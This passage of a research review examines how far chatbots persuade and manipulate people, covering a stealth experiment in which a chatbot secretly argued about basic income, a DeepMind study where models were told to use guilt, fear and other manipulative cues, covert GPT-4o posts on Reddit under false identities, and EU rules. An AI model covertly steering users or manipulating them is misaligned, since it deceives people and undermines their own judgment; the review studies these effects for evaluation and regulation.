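One objection is that researchers pay participants to take part, whereas people at home can close the window. But payment better explains why participants turn up than why they stay. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that participants in the levers study could leave after two turns and still collect their fee, yet the conversations lasted seven turns on average.

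Participants may also know or guess the purpose of the study. In the 2025 election experiments by Lin and colleagues, they knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Such knowledge could inflate the measured effect if participants want to please the researchers, or shrink it if they become wary. Consistent with the second possibility, suggestions of political bias weakened ChatGPT's influence in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*.

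Researchers usually measure outcomes that require little of participants, and they measure them immediately. *Talk2AI* (2026) notes that studies frequently look only at the shift immediately after a single exposure. The petition and donation experiments ask for more, although signing a petition or giving £1 is still a small sacrifice. Finding out whether the effects last requires follow-up surveys.

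Finally, people outside a study can choose whether to discuss politics with an AI at all. Hackenburg and colleagues conceded in the levers study that people might not keep up demanding political discussions outside a survey. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) quote that passage in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* and test the problem directly in a field experiment.

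### A hidden instruction

Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot service, with web search and a voice mode, and emailed invitations to nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About 4,400 enrolled. After participants had used the service for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

The chatbot used by 1,422 people had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. It was told to do this only when a conversation already touched on a topic such as jobs, money or taxes, at most once per conversation, and in a sentence or two. A control group of 1,106 used the chatbot without the instruction. The other 632 also used it without the instruction, but had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI during the final survey.

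Every participant could earn $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, so the researchers were still paying people to use a chatbot, but not to discuss UBI.

| | Eight weeks of stealth | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on attitudes to UBI (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Effect on support for $1,500 a month (pp) | 1 | 21 |
| 95% interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

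The stealth effect is only just statistically significant, and only on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in the predicted direction alone. (The researchers had preregistered that test.)

### Low dose or weak effect

The tenfold gap could mean that the message rarely reached people, or that it had little effect on those it reached. People in the stealth group had about 65 conversations each. UBI came up in 3.4% of these, or slightly more than two per person, and four in ten people never encountered it.

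Even that level of exposure took some help. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention of UBI, so Velez and colleagues added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. They estimate that reaching the same level without these changes would have taken 11 more weeks. UBI was also a favourable topic, because economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

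The two explanations can be separated by dividing the average effect by the increase in exposure. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who met at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points, which gives

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

for each person reached. The published figure is 0.068, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.136. This assumes that the instruction had no effect on people who never met such an argument. An open conversation was therefore about five times as effective as the stealth arguments even among people who received them. Limited reach accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, and the weaker effect per person for a factor of about five.

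The effect was weaker partly because stealth conversations contained less text about UBI. The sentences that named UBI totaled a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 per open one.

Timing probably matters too. People answered the questions immediately after the open conversation, but possibly several weeks after a stealth argument. The stealth effect on those reached was 0.14 SD among people who had an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the survey, and 0.087 SD when the window was a week. These comparisons are exploratory, and people with recent openings may differ from the rest, but fading would produce this pattern. If the effect of the open conversation fell to 40% of its initial size within a month, roughly as in the levers study, it would be 0.14 SD, about twice the stealth effect instead of five times.

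Velez and colleagues also argue that the message was weak, since participants who got more of it were no more persuaded. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third. But this test was too imprecise to settle the matter. If 1.2 conversations per person produced an effect of 0.034 SD, another 1.1 should add about 0.03 SD, but the margin of error on the difference between the two groups was about 0.09 SD, judging by the published interval.

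Secrecy doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. In an earlier pilot on the same service, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 SD more than the balanced one, so hidden persuasion worked reasonably well when the researchers guaranteed that the topic would come up.

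The same two models were more persuasive about UBI in a test on Prolific, a website where people take paid studies. Single conversations there moved opinions by 0.56 and 0.82 SD, compared with 0.36 SD among the voters. Regular survey takers may be easier to persuade than people recruited by email, though the tests may have differed in other ways.

A company with fewer scruples could raise its topic more often, argue at greater length or train the model to persuade. But people rated even this restrained chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them (by 0.12 and 0.13 SD), and said they were less willing to keep using it, though the number of messages they sent didn't fall detectably. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more polarised issues, where people's views are more settled.

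### How long changes last

Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks after the first, but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small. Their experiment therefore can't show how long either effect on UBI attitudes lasted. Other follow-ups mostly show substantial fading:

| Conversation | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Secret argument for social media | 3 weeks | 58% |
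| Secret argument for social media | 9 weeks | 16% (not significant) |
| AI in the levers study | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| AI in the comparison with experts | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| People in the comparison with experts | 5 to 10 months | 5% (not significant) |

The figures in the last two rows come from September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the three opinion studies. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 pp. AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 pp. The follow-up was not preregistered.

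Much of the persuasive effect seems to disappear within weeks, while a small part lasts much longer, though this comes from comparing different studies, which is risky. If the effect instead kept losing 60% of its size every month, only about 0.01% would remain after ten months.

The follow-up detected no effect on new donations after four and a half months, but a small effect may have remained. If the original effect of 21.3 percentage points had shrunk to 14% of its size, as the effect on opinions did, about 3 points would be left. The original comparison with the control group had a margin of error of 4.7 points, so the follow-up would probably have missed an effect that small.

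Some changes have lasted two weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) describes an experiment with 400 participants in which a conversation with AI raised intellectual humility scores compared with a control group, and the difference was the same after 14 days. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also reports effects after two weeks, but it had only about 50 participants and the result was barely significant (p = 0.043). Two weeks is short compared with the months between a conversation in spring and an election in autumn.

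### Pleasing the researcher

Participants sometimes give the answers they think a study is looking for, which psychologists call a demand effect. The open conversation about UBI was vulnerable to this effect. People answered the same three questions just before and just after a chatbot argued with them, and they rated that chatbot as much more intent on persuading them than the neutral one. Anyone who wanted to be helpful would have known which way to shift their answers. The stealth group had far fewer clues, so some of the tenfold gap may reflect politeness rather than persuasion.

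Hackenburg and colleagues argue that neither politeness nor inattention easily explains effects that persist for months. Ten months later, a participant who had only been polite would have to remember which side their partner had taken and still want to please them. Someone who had clicked at random would have no reason to lean the same way again.

This is a good argument, but it covers only the part of the effect that lasted. The other 11 points could have been real changes of opinion that faded, or politeness that ended with the session. People might also remember that they had changed their minds on an issue and give the same answer again without having thought about it since.

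This problem affects the comparison between AI and people less, because participants didn't learn which kind of partner they had and so had similar reasons to oblige both. In the donation experiment, being polite would also have cost them money.

### Elections

The election experiments by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature*, are often cited against the claim that AI persuades people only on issues they don't care about. More than 2,000 American adults rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for one of them, and rated their preference again, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. About 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland took part in similar experiments.

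The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, and Polskie Radio reports that the American effects were about four times those of video advertisements in earlier elections. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were as large as 10 points. David Rand, a senior author, said in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched their voting intentions, as did one in 25 in the United States. About a third of the American effect remained after a month.

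Berkman Klein Center's *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025) quotes the conclusion that conversations with AI "can meaningfully change voter attitudes and voting intentions". The evidence supports this and shows that AI can persuade people about more than obscure policies. But the researchers recruited the voters and arranged the conversations, so the experiments don't show how many people would have such a conversation by choice. Rand, one of the researchers, cautions that people's voting intentions are not the same as their votes. Some people also change their voting intentions during a campaign without talking to a chatbot, so the share of participants who switched doesn't measure the chatbot's effect.

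### Evidence from campaigns

Campaigns have started to use chatbots that imitate a candidate and hold personalised text conversations with thousands of voters at once, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used one even though he is "personally pretty against AI", as CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) quotes him. Covert influence operations reportedly hold such conversations too, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, but none of these accounts shows that the conversations change people's views or behaviour.

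Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI persuasion worked well, we would have seen the results by now. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 midterm elections, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet the Republicans lost badly and polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli also points to OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used its models, in which none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread.

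The reply rate is the most useful of these facts because it measures what experiments leave out. We can infer very little from the election results, because an AI-generated advertisement isn't a conversation, polls go wrong for many reasons, and nobody would notice an effect of a few hundred votes in the national result. The report on influence operations can't include operations that nobody detected.

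Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also identifies attention as the main obstacle. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. On those figures, a campaign with a fixed budget could persuade from a third more voters to about twice as many. That would matter to a campaign, but it is much smaller than the tenfold or hundredfold gain one might expect from how cheaply models write.

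Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, shares these doubts but describes a case to which most of them don't apply. Researchers in Zurich secretly posted replies by GPT-4o on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. The readers weren't paid survey participants and didn't know about the experiment, yet the accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. Some accounts claimed false identities, such as that of a trauma counsellor, so the result doesn't measure the strength of the arguments alone. People also post on this forum because they want others to argue with them, and few voters want that when a campaign texts them.

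The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the comparison with human experts, also describes the real-world impact of such systems as uncertain.

### A rough estimate

A simple formula shows why reach matters so much:

votes gained = people reached × share who engage × effect × share that lasts

The table applies it to a campaign that texts a million voters and to a company that gives its chatbot a hidden instruction covering a million users.

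| | Campaign texts | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1,000,000 (invented) | 1,000,000 (invented) |
| Share who can be won over | 1.7% who reply | 50% who start on the other side (invented) |
| Effect on that group | 4 pp | 1 pp |
| Share that lasts until the vote | One third | All of it (invented) |
| Votes gained | About 230 | 5,000 |

The campaign estimate uses Rand's figure of one in 25 as the effect. This is generous because it assumes that the chatbot caused every switch and that exchanging texts works as well as a conversation in a study. The company estimate uses the effect of 1 percentage point from the UBI experiment, which already includes users who never saw the message, so there is no separate factor for engagement. It allows for no further fading because the instruction would still be in effect on polling day.

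The company's figure is extremely uncertain. The interval for the 1 pp effect implies anything from 8,000 votes lost to 18,500 gained. Opinions about UBI are also probably easier to move than votes. If the effect on votes were a tenth as large (another invented number), the company would gain 500 votes per million users. That is still about twice as many as the campaign would gain, even though the company's effect on each person would be much weaker.

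Making the campaign's chatbot twice as persuasive would raise its gain from about 230 votes to 450. Getting ten times as many people to reply would raise the gain to about 2,300. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise argue that, for digital content in general, exposure varies far more than persuasiveness per exposure. Low reach is therefore a good reason to doubt that campaigns can win elections by texting strangers, but a weaker reason to doubt the influence of companies whose chatbots people already use every day.

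The formula also leaves out repetition, which could make effects accumulate. Velez and colleagues found no sign of this in seven weekly surveys during the stealth experiment, but there were only about two mentions of UBI per person in eight weeks, so effects had little chance to accumulate.

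## Telling manipulation from persuasion and measuring it

A chatbot secretly instructed to argue about basic income seems more manipulative than one that debates the subject openly, even if both make the same arguments. Philosophers disagree about why, and this affects measurement because researchers must decide which replies are manipulative before they can count them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists tactics someone might try after giving reasons has failed, including charm, exaggeration, guilt, nagging and threatening to sulk. A good account of manipulation should cover most of these without covering ordinary persuasion.

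### Four accounts of manipulation

The most familiar account of manipulation, that it bypasses reason, doesn't fit most everyday cases. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest example if it worked as people imagine, with a hidden message making viewers buy a drink without any thought. But someone who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about it, perhaps for days. A wider account, covering every influence other than giving reasons, would include guilt trips, but also dressing smartly for a job interview and graphic warnings about smoking, which few people would call manipulative.

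Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits misdirection and gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgment). But a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone can be manipulating the parent even though the parent knows exactly what the teenager is doing and why.

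Robert Noggle (1996) defines manipulation as trying to give someone a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or too much attention to something unimportant. Iago does all three to Othello. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) discusses Noggle's view as one that focuses on the person doing the influencing. That person manipulates others if he tries to give them a mental state that he himself considers faulty. A salesman who wrongly thinks a good kettle is dangerous would therefore be manipulating his customers by praising it, even though everything he tells them is true. Other philosophers apply an objective standard, under which he would not be manipulating them.

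Nagging is a problem for both versions, because a parent who buys the phone to stop the nagging may have no false beliefs or misplaced feelings. In 2025, Noggle proposed that manipulation works by inducing mistakes of any kind, including acting against one's own better judgment. That covers a parent who gives in and regrets it, but arguably not one who reasonably decides that ending the nagging is worth the price of the phone.

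Michael Klenk argues that manipulation is a kind of carelessness. A manipulator uses whatever method works, without regard to whether it reveals reasons to the other person. This account is attractive for AI because it doesn't require an intention to mislead. But it may be too broad, since a job applicant who wears a suit to make a good impression isn't trying to reveal reasons to the interviewer either.

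Some philosophers treat pressure that falls short of coercion as another form of manipulation, which covers nagging but doesn't explain what pressure and trickery have in common. Shlomo Cohen argues that no definition will work, because manipulation is a cluster of features that an influence can have to different degrees. Anne Barnhill suggests a more practical approach, which is to identify the specific feature that prompts the complaint and ask whether that sort of influence is a problem. Researchers who label tactics in transcripts take the first of these steps, but labelling a tactic doesn't establish whether it was wrong in that case.

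### Deception, coercion and nudging

Deception means causing false beliefs. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) treats it as one kind of manipulation. Playing on someone's emotions can be another kind, and it doesn't have to create a false belief.

Coercion relies on threats or incentives that a person can't reasonably resist. A chatbot that threatened to publish a user's private messages would be coercing the user, who would understand the situation but have no acceptable alternative. Manipulation leaves the person able to refuse, at least in principle.

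A nudge is a subtle, non-coercive change in how someone presents a choice, meant to help people choose better. For example, patients seem more willing to have an operation with a 90% survival rate than one with a 10% fatality rate, although the two figures mean the same thing. People disagree about whether a surgeon who exploits this is manipulating the patient. Defenders of nudges point out that the surgeon has to present the figures somehow. Critics reply that passengers on a crowded train inevitably bump into each other, but this doesn't entitle anyone to push a rival out of the door on purpose. A chatbot also has to put some argument first, so the same dispute arises when it chooses its opening argument by predicted effect.

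### Three cases

The accounts differ on whether some persuasive chatbots are manipulative. Suppose a charity's chatbot truthfully tells a donor, "The money you spent on coffee this week would have fed a child for a month, and you knew that." A second chatbot makes 37 true claims in a few minutes, all favouring one side, faster than anyone could check them. A third is instructed to win support for a policy but presents itself as a neutral assistant.

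| Account | Truthful guilt | Flood of true claims | Hidden aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No | Arguably | No |
| Hidden influence | No | Partly | Yes |
| Faulty mental state | If the guilt is undeserved or excessive | If the overall picture misleads | If the user takes it for neutral advice |
| Carelessness about reasons | If the charity uses guilt only because it works | If the developer cares only about the effect | If it would use bad arguments just as readily |

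Whether the guilt appeal is manipulative depends on whether comfortable people have a moral duty to give more. Researchers can't settle that by analysing the message's wording. If the duty exists, some guilt is appropriate and the message draws attention to a good reason to give; otherwise, it makes people feel guilty without good reason.

The flood of claims is hard to classify because each claim, taken alone, is what rational persuasion should offer. El-Sayed and colleagues say that arguments in a language or technical vocabulary the listener can't follow would be closer to manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. A reader who has no chance to check or weigh the claims is in a similar position, though a milder one, since people can scroll back through a text chat and take their time. A fair selection of claims would also be much less objectionable than one that omits the other side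 entirely.

The third chatbot is the clearest case of hidden influence, though there is still room for doubt because users can see every argument. But they don't know why the chatbot is making those arguments, and they might be more sceptical if they did. The same applies to the petition experiments, in which the models had instructions not to reveal their aim, and to the stealth arguments for and against basic income.

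All four accounts were originally about people, and it is unclear whether a model has the intentions that some of them require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tests many versions of a website and keeps the one that gets the most users to do what the company wants. The algorithm could easily settle on techniques that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One response is that manipulation doesn't require intention. Another is that only people can manipulate, while machines do something similar. One can also blame the developer for not taking enough care to prevent such techniques. The question of intention matters less for measurement, because researchers can observe the techniques and their effects without answering it.

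### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm that AI persuasion can cause. Outcome harm comes from what the person ends up believing or doing. Process harm is the damage manipulation does to a person's ability to decide for themselves, whatever they decide.

Process harm and outcome harm can each occur without the other. A model might use sound reasons to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and the person might then develop an eating disorder, which would be an outcome harm from rational persuasion. A model that frightened a smoker into quitting with invented statistics would cause a process harm despite the good outcome. On this view, rational persuasion involves no process harm, but it can lead to harmful outcomes, as manipulation can.

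El-Sayed and colleagues concentrate on process harm, partly because outcomes vary widely between people. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. They also argue that preventing manipulation will prevent many bad outcomes, since undermining people's judgment makes them more likely to choose badly. This is plausible, but it is an empirical claim.

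Their definition of a manipulative output has three parts. The output must be likely to change or reinforce someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour. It must do so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information. It must also be likely to undermine the person's decision-making. Testing the first part requires a persuasion experiment, and labelled transcripts provide evidence about the second.

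The third part is the hardest to measure, because neither a manipulative phrase nor a change of mind shows that someone's judgment got worse. Researchers could ask people to state the best objection to their new opinion, or explain the chatbot's tactic to them and see whether they stand by their decision. If someone changes their mind back after learning how the chatbot persuaded them, that is some evidence that the process was at fault.

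Many conversations mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites real health benefits and also shames a client about their body. They see little harm in personalisation by itself, since fitting good reasons to someone's circumstances is part of rational persuasion, but the same personal information would also help a model frighten an anxious person.

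### Propensity and efficacy in the DeepMind study

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) announced a large Google DeepMind study that measures a model's propensity to manipulate separately from its efficacy. Propensity is how often the model uses manipulative techniques, and efficacy is how far people's beliefs or actions change after talking to it.

The study had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Each took part in one of three domains:

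- In public policy, they discussed an issue such as facial recognition by the police. They could then say they were willing to sign a petition and give part of a bonus to a campaign group.
- In finance, they divided imaginary money between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and invest a small real bonus.
- In health, they chose between two food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer risks. They could then ask to see a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

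The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all invented. For the investments, at least, the researchers told participants this only afterwards.

About a third of participants talked with a model that had a persuasive goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative techniques. Another third talked with a model that had the same kind of goal but no such instructions. The rest read cards, with no AI involved. The cards were also one-sided, and in finance they gave three arguments for the assigned fund and three against the other.

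The following percentages come from the study's published counts. "Hardened" means that people who started neutral or on the assigned side moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. "Switched" means that people who started on the other side crossed the midpoint.

| Domain and outcome | Manipulation requested | Not requested | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: hardened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
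| Policy: switched | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: willing to sign | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: gave money | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: hardened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: switched | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: sought advice | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: hardened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: switched | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: sought advice | 21% | 21% | 20% |
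| Health: gave up bonus | 11% | 10% | 10% |

In policy and finance, the model generally changed beliefs more than the cards did, whether or not it was instructed to manipulate. It also raised willingness to sign and investment of the bonus, but had no clear effect on donations or on seeking financial advice. In health, the model without instructions to manipulate did worse than the cards at strengthening preferences. Participants there found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable, and the researchers suggest that its safety training on health topics may have made it stick too closely to the information it had.

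Because the control group read persuasive material, these comparisons measure how much more persuasive a conversation is than a few one-sided cards, not the conversation's total effect. This also affects comparisons between domains. The study describes the model as most effective in finance and least effective in health. Yet when the model was asked to manipulate, more people strengthened their preferences in health (59%) than in finance (49%). The cards had the same effect on 58% of people in health but only 17% in finance. The health cards were reviews by other users, which may have been more convincing than analysts' opinions about a fund.

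The petition result partly depends on the belief result. Participants saw only a petition that matched their final opinion, and signing counted only if it was in the direction the model had argued for, so only people who ended up on the model's side could count as signers. Assuming everyone who started on that side stayed there, about 77% of participants ended up on it after requested manipulation, compared with 69% after reading the cards. Of these, 52% and 49% respectively were willing to sign. If the rate had been 49% in both groups, signing would still have risen by about 4 of the observed 7 percentage points, because more people ended up on the model's side. These people also only said that they would sign, while the petition experiments recorded real signatures.

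People in India were more willing than people in the UK and US to take action in the policy and health tasks, although they hardened their beliefs less often. But these comparisons pool the two AI groups with the group that read cards, so they don't show that the AI affected the populations differently. The policies and the value of the bonuses also varied by country.

### Counting manipulative replies

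To measure propensity, a model judge checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on other sources of information, casting doubt on the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it wasn't.

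These are shares of replies, so the share of people who saw a cue was probably much higher. If cues were spread at random across replies, a person who received ten replies would have about a 60% chance of seeing at least one cue without the request (1 − 0.912¹⁰) and about a 97% chance with it. Cues probably cluster in some conversations, which would make both figures lower.

A judge often needs to know facts from outside the reply to recognise a cue. An appeal to fear counts only if it exaggerates or invents a danger, so the judge has to know how dangerous the thing really is. But the definition of an appeal to guilt covers any attempt to make people feel that they are acting badly by doing nothing. The truthful charity appeal about coffee would probably qualify, even if the donor should have given more. A count of cues therefore includes tactics that are often manipulative, though some may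 be justified in context.

The judge labelled 94.8% of clear examples correctly. On a harder set of up to 100 replies per cue that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it matched human labels only 57.3% of the time. Domain experts labelled a small number of these harder replies. Their agreement with the judge was 0.15 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance level, and −0.046 with laypeople. The researchers read this as a sign that the judge had captured something more stable than lay opinion, but it could equally well mean that nobody agrees about the borderline cases. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is large enough to remain despite considerable labelling error, but the exact figures deserve little confidence.

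The researchers also generated conversations with simulated participants, in which the judge found manipulative cues in 64.5% of replies with the request to manipulate and 22.3% without it. Both rates were more than twice those with real people. When a model was told only to help the simulated person decide, the rate was 1.9%. A persuasive goal alone therefore seems to lead to some manipulation, and tests on simulated people may overstate how often real users would encounter it.

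### More manipulation, often with no more effect

Asking the model to manipulate people more than tripled the share of its replies with manipulative cues in the policy conversations, but none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two AI groups. Across all three domains, nine of the twelve comparisons showed no significant difference. The study concludes that propensity doesn't reliably predict efficacy and that evaluations should measure both.

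Measuring both is sensible, but the data don't show that manipulation adds nothing. Before rounding, all twelve outcomes were at least slightly higher when the instructions requested manipulation, and three of the differences were significant (hardening preferences in finance and both belief measures in health). For switching sides on policy, the difference was about 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6, so the request could have added as much as 9 points. The researchers didn't measure cues in finance or health, so it's unknown whether the request raised them by as much there.

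A more detailed analysis compared whether each cue occurred in a conversation with whether the person then changed their beliefs or behaviour. In the corrected version of the study, which fixes a data-filtering error, appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change. Maligning an out-group and casting doubt on other sources were associated with more change in beliefs. These correlations can't establish that guilt and fear put people off or that maligning an out-group persuades them.

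The researchers randomly assigned people to a model with or without the request, but they didn't control when the model used guilt or any other cue. It may have used guilt mainly when someone kept refusing, as the human persuaders in *Persuasion for Good* may have done.

An invented example shows how misleading the correlation could then be. Suppose half of the participants are open-minded and half are stubborn. If the model didn't appeal to guilt, 60% of the open-minded participants and 10% of the stubborn ones would change their minds. Appealing to guilt adds 5 percentage points in either group. The model uses guilt on 10% of the open-minded participants and 90% of the stubborn ones.

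| | Open-minded | Stubborn | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed after an appeal to guilt | 65% | 15% | 20% |
| Changed without one | 60% | 10% | 55% |

Guilt helps in both groups, but because the model mostly uses it on stubborn people, it appears to do great damage overall.

The topic could also produce a misleading correlation. An argument for ending public funding of broadcasters is likely to cast doubt on the news media, while an argument about facial recognition is likely to mention crime or surveillance. If opinions about broadcasters are easier to change, casting doubt will look effective even if it isn't. Conversation length could have a similar effect, because longer conversations give the model more opportunities to use a cue, and people who stay longer may differ from those who don't. The analysis also tested many combinations of cues and outcomes without correcting for their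 number, so a few of the correlations may be due to chance.

The two sets of results could be compatible with strong effects of individual cues. If appeals to guilt made people less likely to be persuaded and maligning outsiders made them more likely, a request that increased both could leave the average outcome about the same. To test this, researchers would have to assign cues one at a time, such as by having the model argue the same case with and without an appeal to guilt. They would also need to compare everyone in each group, including people with whom the model failed to use the assigned cue.

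King presents the method as a toolkit for measuring manipulation "in the real world", but the study's stated limitations are that it was an online experiment with no real-world harm, covered only text, and didn't test highly personalised techniques or focus on vulnerable people. Changing someone's preference between two imaginary supplements is evidence of influence, but only indirect evidence of a capacity for harm.

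### What the European ban requires

Applying legal limits on manipulation by AI requires several kinds of evidence. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique aims at, or results in, materially distorting people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, as the law firm Wiggin notes in its summary.

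| Condition | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|
| A manipulative, deceptive or subliminal technique | Labelled transcripts and the system's instructions |
| Impaired ability to make an informed decision | Tests of what people understood when they decided |
| A decision they would not otherwise have made | A randomized comparison |
| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | What the decision cost people afterwards |

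The DeepMind study provides evidence of the first and third kinds, but hardly any of the second or fourth. A chatbot that shamed people into giving £1 to a good cause might meet the first three conditions, but would be very unlikely to meet the fourth. One that talked pensioners into risking their savings could meet all four.

Even a good randomized comparison can't show which individuals a system influenced. In the finance task, 65% of people who started on the other side switched when the chatbot was asked to manipulate them, compared with 35% after reading the cards. If the chatbot would also have persuaded everyone the cards persuaded, about 46% of the chatbot's switchers would not have switched after reading the cards ((65 − 35)/65), but the comparison can't identify them. This is a bigger obstacle to showing that a system caused one person's loss than to showing that it distorts a group's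 behaviour.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the ban applies even without intent to manipulate. This avoids the question of whether a model can have intentions. It also makes evidence about effects more important, since a developer can't escape the ban just by showing that it meant no harm.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and requires case-by-case assessment, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the ban but aren't binding. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that an amendment added two prohibitions to Article 5 that apply from 2 December 2026. Neither concerns persuasion. Radel-Cormann's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*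 (2026) describes new protections for children and a ban on systems that produce certain realistic images and videos.

### Thresholds for the models themselves

Article 5 covers AI systems and how people use them. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which the EU published to help developers comply with other parts of the Act, also covers the underlying models. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Independent experts, including Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, chaired the groups that drafted it. In a statement reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, the chairs say they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have the safety chapter's obligations.

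Signing the Code is voluntary. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. For each, a company has to estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and reduce it if not.

A persuasion experiment supplies only part of that estimate. Severity depends on what people would do after the model influenced them, and likelihood depends on who would use it to manipulate others and how many people they could reach. A rise of 10 percentage points in support for a policy might be harmless in one setting but decide a referendum in another. There is no agreed way yet to convert a measured effect into an estimate of severity and likelihood. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses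 AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that, at its third meeting, a taskforce of companies that had signed the Code was still discussing how to identify harmful manipulation scenarios.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy for identifying and managing dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm on a large scale. The company's 2026 study can test whether a model changes beliefs and behaviour in such settings more than a set of cards does, but it doesn't establish how large the difference would have to be before severe harm became likely. Because the threshold is defined in terms of harm, applying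 it requires at least a rough figure for that difference.

How long the effect lasts would also matter more in some settings than in others. A change in political opinion that fades within a few months may do no damage if the election is a year away, but a bad investment or a dangerous health decision can do lasting damage even if the person regrets it the next day.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories in its Preparedness Framework, under which it tests models for severe risks before release. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, including by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse.

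If reach limits persuasion more than skill does, watching for large influence campaigns may prevent more harm than testing how well a model argues. But investigations happen after release and can miss misuse. They are also poorly suited to cases where nobody is misusing the product, such as when a model learns manipulative habits in training and uses them in ordinary conversations. Detecting those habits requires measuring the model's propensity to manipulate, preferably before release. Finding out whether they change what people do also requires a control group.

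## Ethical arguments about persuasion by AI

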